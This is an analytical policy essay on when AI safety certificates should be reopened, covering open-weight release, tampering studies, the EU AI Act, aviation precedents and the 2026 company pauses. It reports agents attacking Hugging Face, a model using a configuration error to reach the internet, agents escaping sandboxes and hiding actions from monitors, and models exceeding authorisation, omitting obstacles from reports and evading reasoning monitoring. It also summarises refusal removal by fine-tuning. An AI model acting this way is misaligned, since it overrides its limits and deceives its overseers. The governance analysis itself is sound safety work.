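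Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for outsiders who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. The proposal seems modest because the monitoring places almost no burden on a provider.

A condition that bans testing for commercial purposes could exclude the paid auditors who issue certificates, so their contracts would need to give them a right to test. If testers have to give notice beforehand, a provider could serve the certified version on the day of the test. The rule should let them give notice afterwards, once they have their samples.

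## Why should a move to open weights reopen certification?

Outside monitoring of a hosted model works because one company runs the model and is accountable for it. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, alter it and pass it on. Comparing versions would not reveal this change in access if the published file is identical to the one that examiners certified.

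### The steps of access

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access into three choices: which part of a model to share, what people may do with it, and which groups may do so. The groups include a company's own staff, auditors, researchers and the public. The table applies these choices to the five usual steps.

| Step | What people gain | Safeguards that remain |
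|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and the company's own agents can use the model, often with more access to company systems than a customer would get | All of them, if the developer applies them to itself |
| Selected partners | Named outsiders can use functions that the public can't | Contracts, identity checks, monitoring and withdrawal; the developer may relax refusals and filters |
| Hosted service | Anyone with an account can send requests and build products | Refusals, filters, monitoring, bans and withdrawal |
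| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers can change the model's behaviour without holding its weights | Filters, monitoring, bans, withdrawal and screening of the customer's training data; refusals may weaken |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware can run, alter, combine and redistribute the model | Refusals and gaps in the model's knowledge, until someone removes them |

Risk rises unevenly from one row to the next, though Kembery and colleagues warn that calling access a "spectrum" can suggest otherwise. For example, a few partners with an unfiltered model could do more damage than a million customers with a filtered one. The largest increase comes with the last step, open weights, because it is the only one a developer cannot reverse.

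OpenAI limited access based on risk when it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's launch announcement describes plans to expand access and loosen the cyber safeguards through its Daybreak programme. A certificate for the public version would not cover Daybreak users, even if the weights stayed the same.

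Wide internal use should also count as a change of access. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came from agents inside OpenAI's test systems, before any customer was involved. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, requires the developer to have automated monitoring of a model's reasoning and limits on its permissions in place before giving staff a model that could sabotage the company's safety work. If a model could greatly speed up AI research, a governance board and an outside organisation must first approve the case for using it internally.

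A developer can't reasonably reopen an assessment whenever another employee gets an account. It would be better to reassess when the model is first used outside the testing team, and when its agents can first change the company's code or security systems. The reassessment could focus on propensity and monitoring, since the developer knows its staff and can stop the model at any time.

### The argument from lost safeguards

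The argument for reopening a hosted certificate before the weights become public has four premises:

1. The certificate relied on filters, monitoring, account bans and the developer's ability to withdraw the model.
2. Publication ends the developer's control over all of these.
3. People who hold the weights can remove the trained refusals.
4. Later gains in elicitation will apply to copies that nobody can recall.

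If all four are true, the finding that the hosted model was safe enough does not carry over to the open one.

Certificates for the most capable models generally rely on these safeguards. Under METR's template, a developer may not publish the weights of a model that could help non-experts make biological weapons, and may offer it to customers only with identity checks, monitoring, refusals and filters. The template doesn't expressly forbid publishing the weights of a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks, but it requires identity checks and monitoring for that model too, which no developer could provide for downloaded copies.

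A weaker coding agent might earn its certificate solely because it can't complete a serious attack even without filters, in which case losing the filters would do little harm. However, that finding depends on what the examiners tried, and examiners of a hosted service have little reason to retrain the model as an attacker could. The model would still need a new test before its weights are published, though perhaps a much shorter one.

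A developer who releases a model's weights loses nearly all control over how it is used. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can trivially disable filters supplied alongside a model. Many people will still use the model through a hosting firm that keeps the filters on, but an attacker can avoid such firms. Licences also offer little protection. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, give the example of Meta, whose open models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

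The loss of account bans matters even if nobody alters the weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, an update to the International AI Safety Report, write that attackers who get ten attempts can still bypass models' defences against malicious inputs about half the time. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5,

which makes p about 7 per cent. A service that bans an attacker after two attempts holds the chance of success to about 13 per cent. An attacker with a private copy can make 100 attempts, and the chance rises to 99.9 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, and a banned user can open another account, but the comparison shows how much a modest refusal can owe to the monitoring around it.

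People with a model's weights can train its refusals away instead of repeatedly trying to get around them. Casper and colleagues report that developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but that independent testers have usually broken the defences within several hundred training steps. Thousands of modified text models with their safeguards disabled are already in circulation. One skilled person can retrain a model and share the result, so the risk isn't limited to criminals who can do it themselves.

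OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within days of noticing that an update had made it sycophantic. It can't do the same for copies of its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone, according to Casper and colleagues. If someone finds a better way to prompt or equip the model next year, the method will work on every existing copy.

An open model therefore needs a larger safety margin than a hosted one. Suppose, for illustration, that every 12 months better elicitation doubles the length of task a fixed model can complete. A hosted model that examiners will review in six months then needs a margin of 2^0.5, or about 1.4 times, while an open model that people use for three years needs 2^3, or 8 times.

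One objection is that attackers will have moved to a better model long before the three years are up. This is often true, but only if somebody has published one by then. In that case the older model no longer matters, because the danger now comes from the newer one.

Publishing stolen weights removes the same safeguards as a release by the developer. Under a closed model's certificate, a confirmed theft should therefore count as a change of access, in addition to any incident report the developer must file.

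### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the best public example of an assessment designed for open release. It explains that such an assessment should include a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model. OpenAI therefore made dangerous versions of gpt-oss-120b before publication, which it did not release.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests. They then trained others to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and in cybersecurity, using 264 practice challenges.

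Removing the model's refusals was easy. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. On a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model had scored 0 because it refused to answer. The fully modified version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. Examiners who tested only the released version would have recorded a score of 0 for a model that, once modified, could beat experts on the same questions.

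The other results were more reassuring. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI also compared it with o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. The modified model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four internal biology tests and lower on the other three, and its average on four outside tests from SecureBio was similar to o3's. In cybersecurity, the extra training produced at most a small gain, and every model failed all the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even a determined attacker could not bring gpt-oss-120b to the "High" level.

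This is probably a lower estimate, because Wallace and colleagues had limited specialist data, used simple tools around the model, and didn't restore the biological texts that OpenAI had removed before training. The finding also applies to a model from August 2025. AISI has since seen newer models complete entire attacks on simulated networks, so a developer of a current frontier model couldn't reuse OpenAI's result.

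The study shows that such an assessment is practical before release, but few developers seem to do one. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before publication.

### Safeguards that travel with the weights

If filters and monitoring end at publication, the remaining option is to try to build protection into the weights. The most promising method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing it from the training data.

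O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For one, they removed every document containing two or more terms from a list linked to biological threats, about 8 per cent of the main training collection. Another used a second, more careful filter in the final stage of training, to keep more harmless biology. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training and didn't measurably reduce the models' general abilities.

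The filtered models knew much less about the targeted subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best protections added after training could withstand. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly wore away the main alternative, circuit breaking, which disrupts the way a model processes dangerous topics. Resistance to ordinary fine-tuning is an advantage for an open model, since most people who modify it will have no bad intentions.

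The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it. On a 1,000-question test, they did well when the researchers gave them passages containing the answers. Circuit breaking helped defend against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably note that a person who can find the passage could also read it without the model. The model might still save that person time, or explain a passage they couldn't follow.

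Removing only some of the biological data from a model's training may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved certain biological data in the training of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found no substantial difference in biology performance between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction.

The newest evidence on the cost of undoing data filtering comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, several of whom work at AISI, trained models of protein sequences in five sizes, with and without data on viruses. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely intact. The effect grew with model size. But further training on the missing data restored almost all of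 the lost performance. For the largest model, which had 3 billion weights, this cost $47 to $79 in computing time.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that an attacker could reverse the safeguard from *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. The 10,000 steps of resistance and the estimate of under $100 therefore describe much the same experiment. The number of steps is useful for comparing defences, but an examiner who wants to know whether a defence will stop an attacker should ask how much it would cost to reverse.

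Larger models cost more to restore, which gives some grounds for optimism. If the cost rose in proportion to size, restoring a model with 300 billion weights would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000. This is a crude extrapolation from small protein models, but it is far below the budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

The estimates leave out the cost of finding suitable data. For viral proteins that cost is small because most of the data are public, but it could be much higher for laboratory know-how that nobody has written down. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models learned about a viral family mostly from data on that family and did not readily generalise from other families. Restricting access to the most dangerous data might therefore keep filtering effective for longer. However, their study measured performance on prediction tasks, not the ability to cause harm.

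According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works best for whole areas of science and less well for simple tendencies such as offensive language. They consider it an open question whether filtering works against hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. The developer of the coding agent, for example, could hardly filter out everything about security flaws and still sell an agent that fixes them.

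Researchers have only begun to compare these defences using the same tests. Earlier studies used different attacks and measures, so *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. For now, examiners can reasonably credit a built-in safeguard with delaying unskilled users and surviving changes made without harmful intent, but they shouldn't rely on it to stop a capable attacker.

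### The case for open weights

Publishing a model's weights has large benefits, some of them for safety. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Outside researchers need the weights to study a model's internals, and with them they can repeat each other's experiments without asking a company for permission. Kembery and colleagues add that overly restrictive access could delay safety research when it is most useful, before models become more dangerous.

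Open models also spread power more widely. A small company can adapt one to a language the large developers neglect, and doesn't depend on a supplier that might raise prices or withdraw the service. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone else. The economic value is harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open science in general adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy, but concede they have little direct evidence about advanced open models.

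Open weights also help certification, because a hospital that downloads them can check the file's hash and keep that version for as long as it likes. This solves much of the problem of silent updates, at least for users who want to run the certified model.

The main argument against a strict reassessment is the marginal-risk test, which measures how much a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other resources. If people can already download an equally capable model, releasing another gives attackers little new, while withholding it denies everyone else the benefits. OpenAI applied this test to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that on most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released version. The modified version was generally the strongest open model, but by a small margin.

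That comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI gave its own model extra training and left the rival models unmodified. A fair comparison would modify the rival models too, though this takes a lot of computing power. Even a developer with a strong case under the marginal-risk test would have to make this comparison first, so the test supports a different kind of reassessment rather than none.

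The test is most persuasive if open models follow close behind closed ones. Estimates of the gap have been shrinking. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year. *TamperBench* describes it as "only several months".

Suppose the best open models lag the best closed ones by three to seven months. A company that releases the weights of its best closed model today makes that capability freely available three to seven months before somebody else would have. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates for frontier models, the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 to 3.4 times as long as the best open ones can (2^(3/4) to 2^(7/4)). The delay also gives software companies time to use the closed model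 to find and repair flaws in their products before attackers can use a similar model without supervision.

So the lag supports releasing a model that matches existing open ones. It's a much weaker argument for releasing a frontier model, and an examiner can't use it to judge whether the open models already in circulation are safe.

### Many small additions

Each release in a series can pass the marginal-risk test even if the series as a whole creates a serious danger. Suppose the rule allows any release that raises the capability of the best open model by no more than 5 per cent. After 15 releases at that limit, capability has grown by a factor of about 2.1 (1.05^15), yet each developer can truthfully say that its model added little.

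Wallace and colleagues themselves advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could otherwise bring open models to a high or critical level without any clear jump.

A release can also lower the standard other companies have to meet. METR's template, which draws mainly on the Code of Practice, drops the requirement to protect unreleased weights from theft if a more capable open model is already on the market. This makes sense for any one model, since a thief would gain little. But each release of a more capable open model means other developers no longer have to protect their weaker unreleased ones.

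An examiner can withhold approval without claiming that the release alone caused the danger. This makes it easier to answer defenders of the marginal-risk test who reply that holding back a model achieves little if a rival will publish a slightly better one next month anyway.

Two limits avoid that choice. A release would have to add little to existing open models, and the modified model would have to stay below a fixed level of dangerous capability. A model above that level would fail even if rival models had already exceeded it. This will sometimes block a release that would have changed very little, but without a fixed limit, a series of releases that each added little would never be stopped, however dangerous the models became.

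### Open models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act exempts developers of open models from some duties. Under Article 53(2), a developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or an information package for companies that build on the model. To qualify, the developer must let people use, change and share the model, and must publish the weights and basic information about the model's design and use. Article 54(6) also exempts such developers based outside the EU from appointing a representative there.

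All of these exemptions lapse if the model presents systemic risk. The developer must then provide the same documentation as the developer of a closed model, and meet the risk assessment, incident reporting and security duties for the most advanced models. Developers of all general-purpose models, open or closed, must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The developer in the earlier example, which used 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train its model, would therefore not become exempt by publishing the weights. A developer that used a tenth as much compute would normally not have to provide the documentation, even though publishing the weights would end its control over filters and monitoring. That exemption is reasonable while smaller models can do little harm, but Wallace and colleagues think even small open models could reach OpenAI's "High" level if progress continues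 at a similar pace. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even below the compute threshold, and it may need to do so more often for open models.

The Act doesn't settle whether publishing a model's weights should reopen an existing assessment, and the Code of Practice mentions user access only as a point at which to run lighter tests. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code recognises that developers can't easily monitor open models after release, and places more emphasis on safeguards and documentation beforehand. An express rule would be clearer. It should require developers to finish a new assessment before they publish the weights of any model with systemic risk.

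### What an assessment for open release must test

When assessing a model for open release, assessors can skip some expensive work, such as testing whether account checks and usage monitoring catch attackers, but they have to apply a stricter standard to other questions.

| Question | Hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Which version should examiners test? | The model with its refusals and filters | Also versions they have modified to remove refusals and strengthen dangerous skills |
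| What resources might an attacker have? | What a customer can do before the developer notices | The computers, data and staff of a well-funded group |
| What information can the model use? | Whatever the service's tools can reach | Any document or tool that a user can supply |
| How long must the safety margin last? | Until the next review, with withdrawal as a fallback | As long as people have reason to use the model |
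| What could weaken the safeguards by accident? | Mainly the developer's own updates and hosted fine-tuning | Any user's fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model |

Examiners should report how much money, data and skill it takes to overcome a model's built-in safeguards, as well as how many training steps. They also need to try more than one kind of attack. Casper and colleagues note that most studies of tampering focus on fine-tuning, and that a defence can withstand one attack and fail against another. Nobody can test every modification, so the certificate should state which ones the examiners tried and with what resources.

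Reassessment needn't be a heavy burden for every model. If a small model is still far below the danger level after examiners remove its refusals and give it some specialist training, they can stop there. The full worst-case study makes sense for models near a threshold.

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which openness depends on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain fully open. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download the weights, similar to the access controls on medical databases such as the UK Biobank. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can experiment with the model without downloading its weights.

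The proposal has an obvious appeal, because it preserves much of the research benefit without giving the model to everyone. The download tier is its weak point. If 500 researchers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39 per cent.

The figures are invented, but a single leak can make a restricted release public. A model that would be unacceptable with open weights should therefore stay in the sandbox, unless it goes to very few recipients and their security is strong.

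Hosted fine-tuning fits well between the sandbox and publication of the weights. Kembery and colleagues recommend it as a reversible way to support more uses, and it lets a developer watch what customers try to do. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer preparing for open release would usually leave the fine-tuning data unrestricted at this stage to see realistic misuse. That would give examiners useful evidence, but I think a dangerous model should be opened to unrestricted fine-tuning only with identified customers and filters on the results.

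Technical ways of sharing part of a model are less mature. A developer can keep some layers on its own servers, but this slows the model down, and researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers of a large model. Encryption schemes that let people run a model without being able to read its weights can handle only tens of millions of weights in practice.

Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without direct access to them. Researchers and small companies outside the few countries that build such models would lose the most. Developers could reduce this loss by offering sandboxes and hosted fine-tuning on published terms, with an independent body to hear appeals from people they turn away.

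## What should happen when a trigger fires?

A trigger starts a reassessment, but it doesn't determine how much the examiners should look at or whether people can keep using the model in the meantime. These two decisions are largely separate. If the coding agent seems to have broken into a stranger's server, the developer would have good reason to cut its internet access that afternoon, even if a day of checking might explain what happened. A planned new version may need weeks of testing without any restriction on the old one.

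### Six responses

| Response | What it involves | When it fits | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log and disclose | The developer records the event and its reasons for going no further, and tells the examiner | The event can't plausibly affect a premise of the certificate | Developer |
| Test the affected part | Testers rerun the tests behind one premise and any that depend on it | The event casts doubt on one premise | Developer or auditor |
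| Reassess in full | The examiner reviews every premise | Several premises are in doubt, or the original tests are | Auditor or authority |
| Restrict access meanwhile | The developer removes a tool, limits who can use the model or tightens the filters | Harm could occur before the tests finish | Developer, or an authority if the developer refuses |
| Suspend the certificate | The examiner announces that nobody should rely on the finding for now | A premise has probably failed, or the examiner can't get the evidence | Auditor or authority |
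| Withdraw the model | The developer stops offering it | No lesser restriction makes the risk acceptable | Developer or authority |

Logging, testing and full reassessment gather and assess evidence about the model, while restriction, suspension and withdrawal limit what people can do with it until that evidence is available. A sensible response often combines both kinds of measure, such as a narrow test and a temporary ban on one tool.

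The effect of suspending a certificate depends on what others have tied to it, such as a hospital's purchasing contract or an insurance policy. If nothing is tied to it, suspension is only a public warning, because it doesn't switch the model off. For models with open weights, a warning may be the only option, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Acting before the reassessment ends

Four kinds of fact justify a restriction before the examiners have finished:

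- The harm is continuing, for example because the agent still holds working passwords to someone else's network.
- A safeguard that the certificate relied on has stopped working.
- The developer is about to do something it can't reverse, such as publishing the weights.
- The examiner can't trust the evidence, because logs are missing or nobody knows which version is running.

For less clear cases, a rough calculation helps. Let p be the probability that a premise has failed, h the expected weekly harm if it has and the model stays unrestricted, and r the weekly cost of the restriction to users and the developer. A restriction is worthwhile if

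p·h > r.

The length of the reassessment doesn't affect the decision, because the harm and the cost both grow with each week of waiting. Suppose p is 10 per cent and h is $5 million. The expected harm is then $500,000 a week, which justifies removing a network tool at a cost of $200,000 a week. A complete shutdown costing $3 million a week would be justified only if p exceeded 60 per cent. Evidence too weak to justify a shutdown can therefore still justify a cheap restriction.

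The developer can act fastest, so it should be free to tighten its own safeguards without asking anyone. The auditor or authority that issued the certificate should decide whether it stands. A forced withdrawal of the model overrides its owner and affects every customer, so only a public authority should be able to order one, under a law that limits the authority's power.

In the summer of 2026, a US export-control order took Anthropic's frontier models out of service for nineteen days. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticises the government for acting without published criteria or a defined path to reinstatement. Universities, health systems and banks that had built on the models learned without warning that a government decision could cut them off from an important supplier.

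A new federal framework gives the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. De Mooy wants every review under it to end in one of five ways: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. The government would have to give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. If time ran out, the developer could release the model.

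Releasing a model by default when the agency misses its deadline is reasonable before launch, since the agency could otherwise block the model indefinitely by doing nothing. It would be a poor rule after a confirmed break-in, because the developer could withhold its logs until the deadline passed. An emergency restriction could instead lapse after, say, 30 days unless the authority renews it and gives reasons, and the count could pause while the authority waits for evidence from the developer.

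### Three proposals for keeping a certificate current

The main proposals differ most in what happens if nobody does anything.

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a US regulator for frontier AI modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The regulator would approve a model for stated conditions of deployment and issue instructions for keeping it safe afterwards. It could later suspend or revoke the certificate, or fine the developer, depending on what its inspections found. Certificates would not need regular renewal, so one that nobody questioned would stay in force. *Certified Safe* gives the speed of AI progress as the reason, presumably because newer models soon replace older ones. This reason is less convincing for a model that a bank has built into its systems and plans to keep for years. Periodic tests using the latest elicitation methods would partly make up for the lack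 of renewal.

If reassessment required developers to wait for approval before repairing a flaw, attackers could exploit the flaw in the meantime. To avoid this delay, *Certified Safe* proposes that the developer notify the regulator before fine-tuning a model to fix a safety problem, and that the model normally stay in service while testers repeat a representative sample of the evaluations. This is mostly right, but small fine-tunes can have wide effects, so the developer should at least briefly test the model's refusals and dangerous capabilities before the fix goes live.

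Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes that each deployment have a licence that expires automatically on a set date. The licence covers the model, its data, the actions it can take, its human oversight, its shutdown controls and its intended use. An assessor scores the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability, and every score must reach a threshold set for that country and field. The licence can be revoked after a serious incident, a change beyond the approved scope, the discovery of faulty evidence or a rise in the thresholds.

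The proposal is one author's untested blueprint. It defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, yet approves systems with high scores, so the rule makes sense only if a high score means low risk. It would also let any one of three bodies (insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators) terminate a licence. This protects the public if one of them is too close to the developer, but makes wrongful revocations more likely. If each body has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly revoking a licence in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrongful revocation is 1 − 0.98^3, or about 6 per cent. Suddenly stopping a system that a hospital uses to sort emergency patients could itself be dangerous.

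Under a third approach, live certification, a certificate lists the conditions it depends on, and a material change to any of them downgrades its status until someone has reviewed the change. Its advocates argue that some findings stay valid for longer than others. An examiner might review a company's governance and security once or twice a year, and examine training runs, releases and incidents as they occur. Software would continuously check the hosted service's behaviour and settings, which can change in a day.

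This is the most attractive of the three approaches, because one outdated finding doesn't have to invalidate the whole certificate. But it requires agreement on which changes are material, and there is none for gains in capability. An expiry date would still be a useful backstop for changes that nobody notices. When that date passes, the certificate should lapse, but the model shouldn't automatically shut down.

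### What aviation shows about partial reassessment

Aviation regulators have long had to decide how much of an aircraft to re-examine after a change. US rules define a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major, and the manufacturer must give the FAA evidence to support them.

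A separate "changed-product rule" determines which safety standards a changed aircraft must meet. The default is the latest standards, with exceptions for parts the change doesn't affect, for changes that aren't "significant", and for cases where the latest standards would add little safety or be impractical. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold. The test based on assumptions would work well for AI, because it depends on whether the reasons for a certificate still hold, however small the change looks.

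The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can go wrong. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX fifty years later as an amendment to the same certificate. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed its handling. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS was originally meant for rare high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised that limit to 2.5 degrees. In this form, MCAS could act on a false reading from a single sensor. It did so on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

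The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, but not to the sensor failure that could cause it. That failure sets off several other cockpit warnings, so real crews faced a much more confusing situation than the pilots in the tests. An international panel of aviation authorities found no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function in the certification documents. Boeing had also reused data and assumptions from an earlier configuration without adequately checking that they still suited the whole aircraft. The panel recommended that regulators examine every change for its effect on the whole aircraft.

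*Certified Safe* argues for copying the FAA's methods partly because American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, because they happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Elsewhere, the proposal does say that Boeing persuaded the FAA in 2014 to waive a certification requirement for the MAX, and that the company covered up what it knew about unsafe systems. The FAA's methods may still be the best available model, but they are less reliable than the American death toll suggests.

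Partial reassessment can still work for AI if it covers the connections between parts. Suppose the coding agent gains a tool for sending email. Testers should examine the tool, then the filters and monitors designed when the agent couldn't send email, and then some complete jobs with everything switched on. If the developer later gives the tool more power, as Boeing did with MCAS, the earlier decision to classify the change as minor should no longer count.

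The MAX also shows when regulators should act before anyone knows the cause. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. The FAA waited two more days, until new data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths. Investigators were far from finished, but two fatal crashes with a common pattern justified grounding the aircraft. It didn't return to service in the United States for 20 months.

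### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have begun to pause work when their own triggers fire. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped training intended for products for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The table covers later cases and one at Anthropic from the same summer.

| Case | What prompted it | How long it lasted | What had to happen first |
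|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days, until 1 October | Repairs, tighter network limits, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal tests of whether it stayed within its authority and how it reported its work | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, 50 days later | A model that met OpenAI's own standard |
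| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations, summer | Break-ins at other organisations during misconfigured tests | Temporary, with no clear public end date | Stricter rules for evaluations |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, November | No incident; a decision to apply a higher standard | At least six weeks, until January | Better protection of the weights and better alignment |

News reports disagree about why OpenAI paused training in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed incidents involving federal websites. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes it to the research model's internet access. The dates favour the second account. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began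 (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*), so the pause started on about 20 September, several days before the disclosure.

OpenAI at first promised to resume only when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards", which outsiders cannot check. It then ran a more concrete test, in which teams of agents tried to escape from its restricted environments and succeeded. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and cut off internet access before restarting. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but agents might still find one with more effort.

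The Straits Times reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, had also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. If a certificate had covered these systems, the restart should have waited for that verification. OpenAI instead decided on its own to restart, and described the repairs publicly three weeks after training resumed.

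Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports more specifically that the model was weak at staying within the user's authorisation and at telling the user what work it had done.

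OpenAI's safety report for the replacement is only partly reassuring. According to the report, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. The omissions resemble one of the faults for which OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1. Since these comparisons are with GPT-6, GPT-6.2 may still be a clear improvement on the rejected model. But outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met a standard that GPT-6.1 had failed or OpenAI relaxed the standard, though they could if OpenAI published the standard and both models' results.

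Anthropic responded more narrowly by halting external cyber evaluations, the activity that had gone wrong. The company also paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic tightened its evaluation rules and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Developers use cyber evaluations to learn whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, so a long halt could leave the next trigger undetected. Tests on an isolated network should replace the suspended ones as soon as possible.

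Anthropic's later delay was not a response to a trigger. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei postponed the first stage of training from November to January, and will extend the delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, which gives examiners a short time to assess it first.

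Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The post concedes that some delay probably occurred, since the company disclosed one in its stock-market prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. The criticism also applies to OpenAI. Both companies showed that a pause of days or weeks is possible in a competitive market, but neither had to convince anyone else before resuming. Amodei himself now wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and a power to block models whose safeguards are too weak for their capabilities.

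### False alarms and misses

A trigger that fires too easily wastes money and examiners' time, while one that rarely fires lets outdated certificates stand. The basic rule is to reopen a certificate when

p × H > C,

where p is the probability that the certificate no longer holds, H is the harm that a reassessment would avoid if it doesn't, and C is the cost of testing and delay. If C is $2 million and H is $50 million, reopening makes sense whenever p exceeds 4 per cent.

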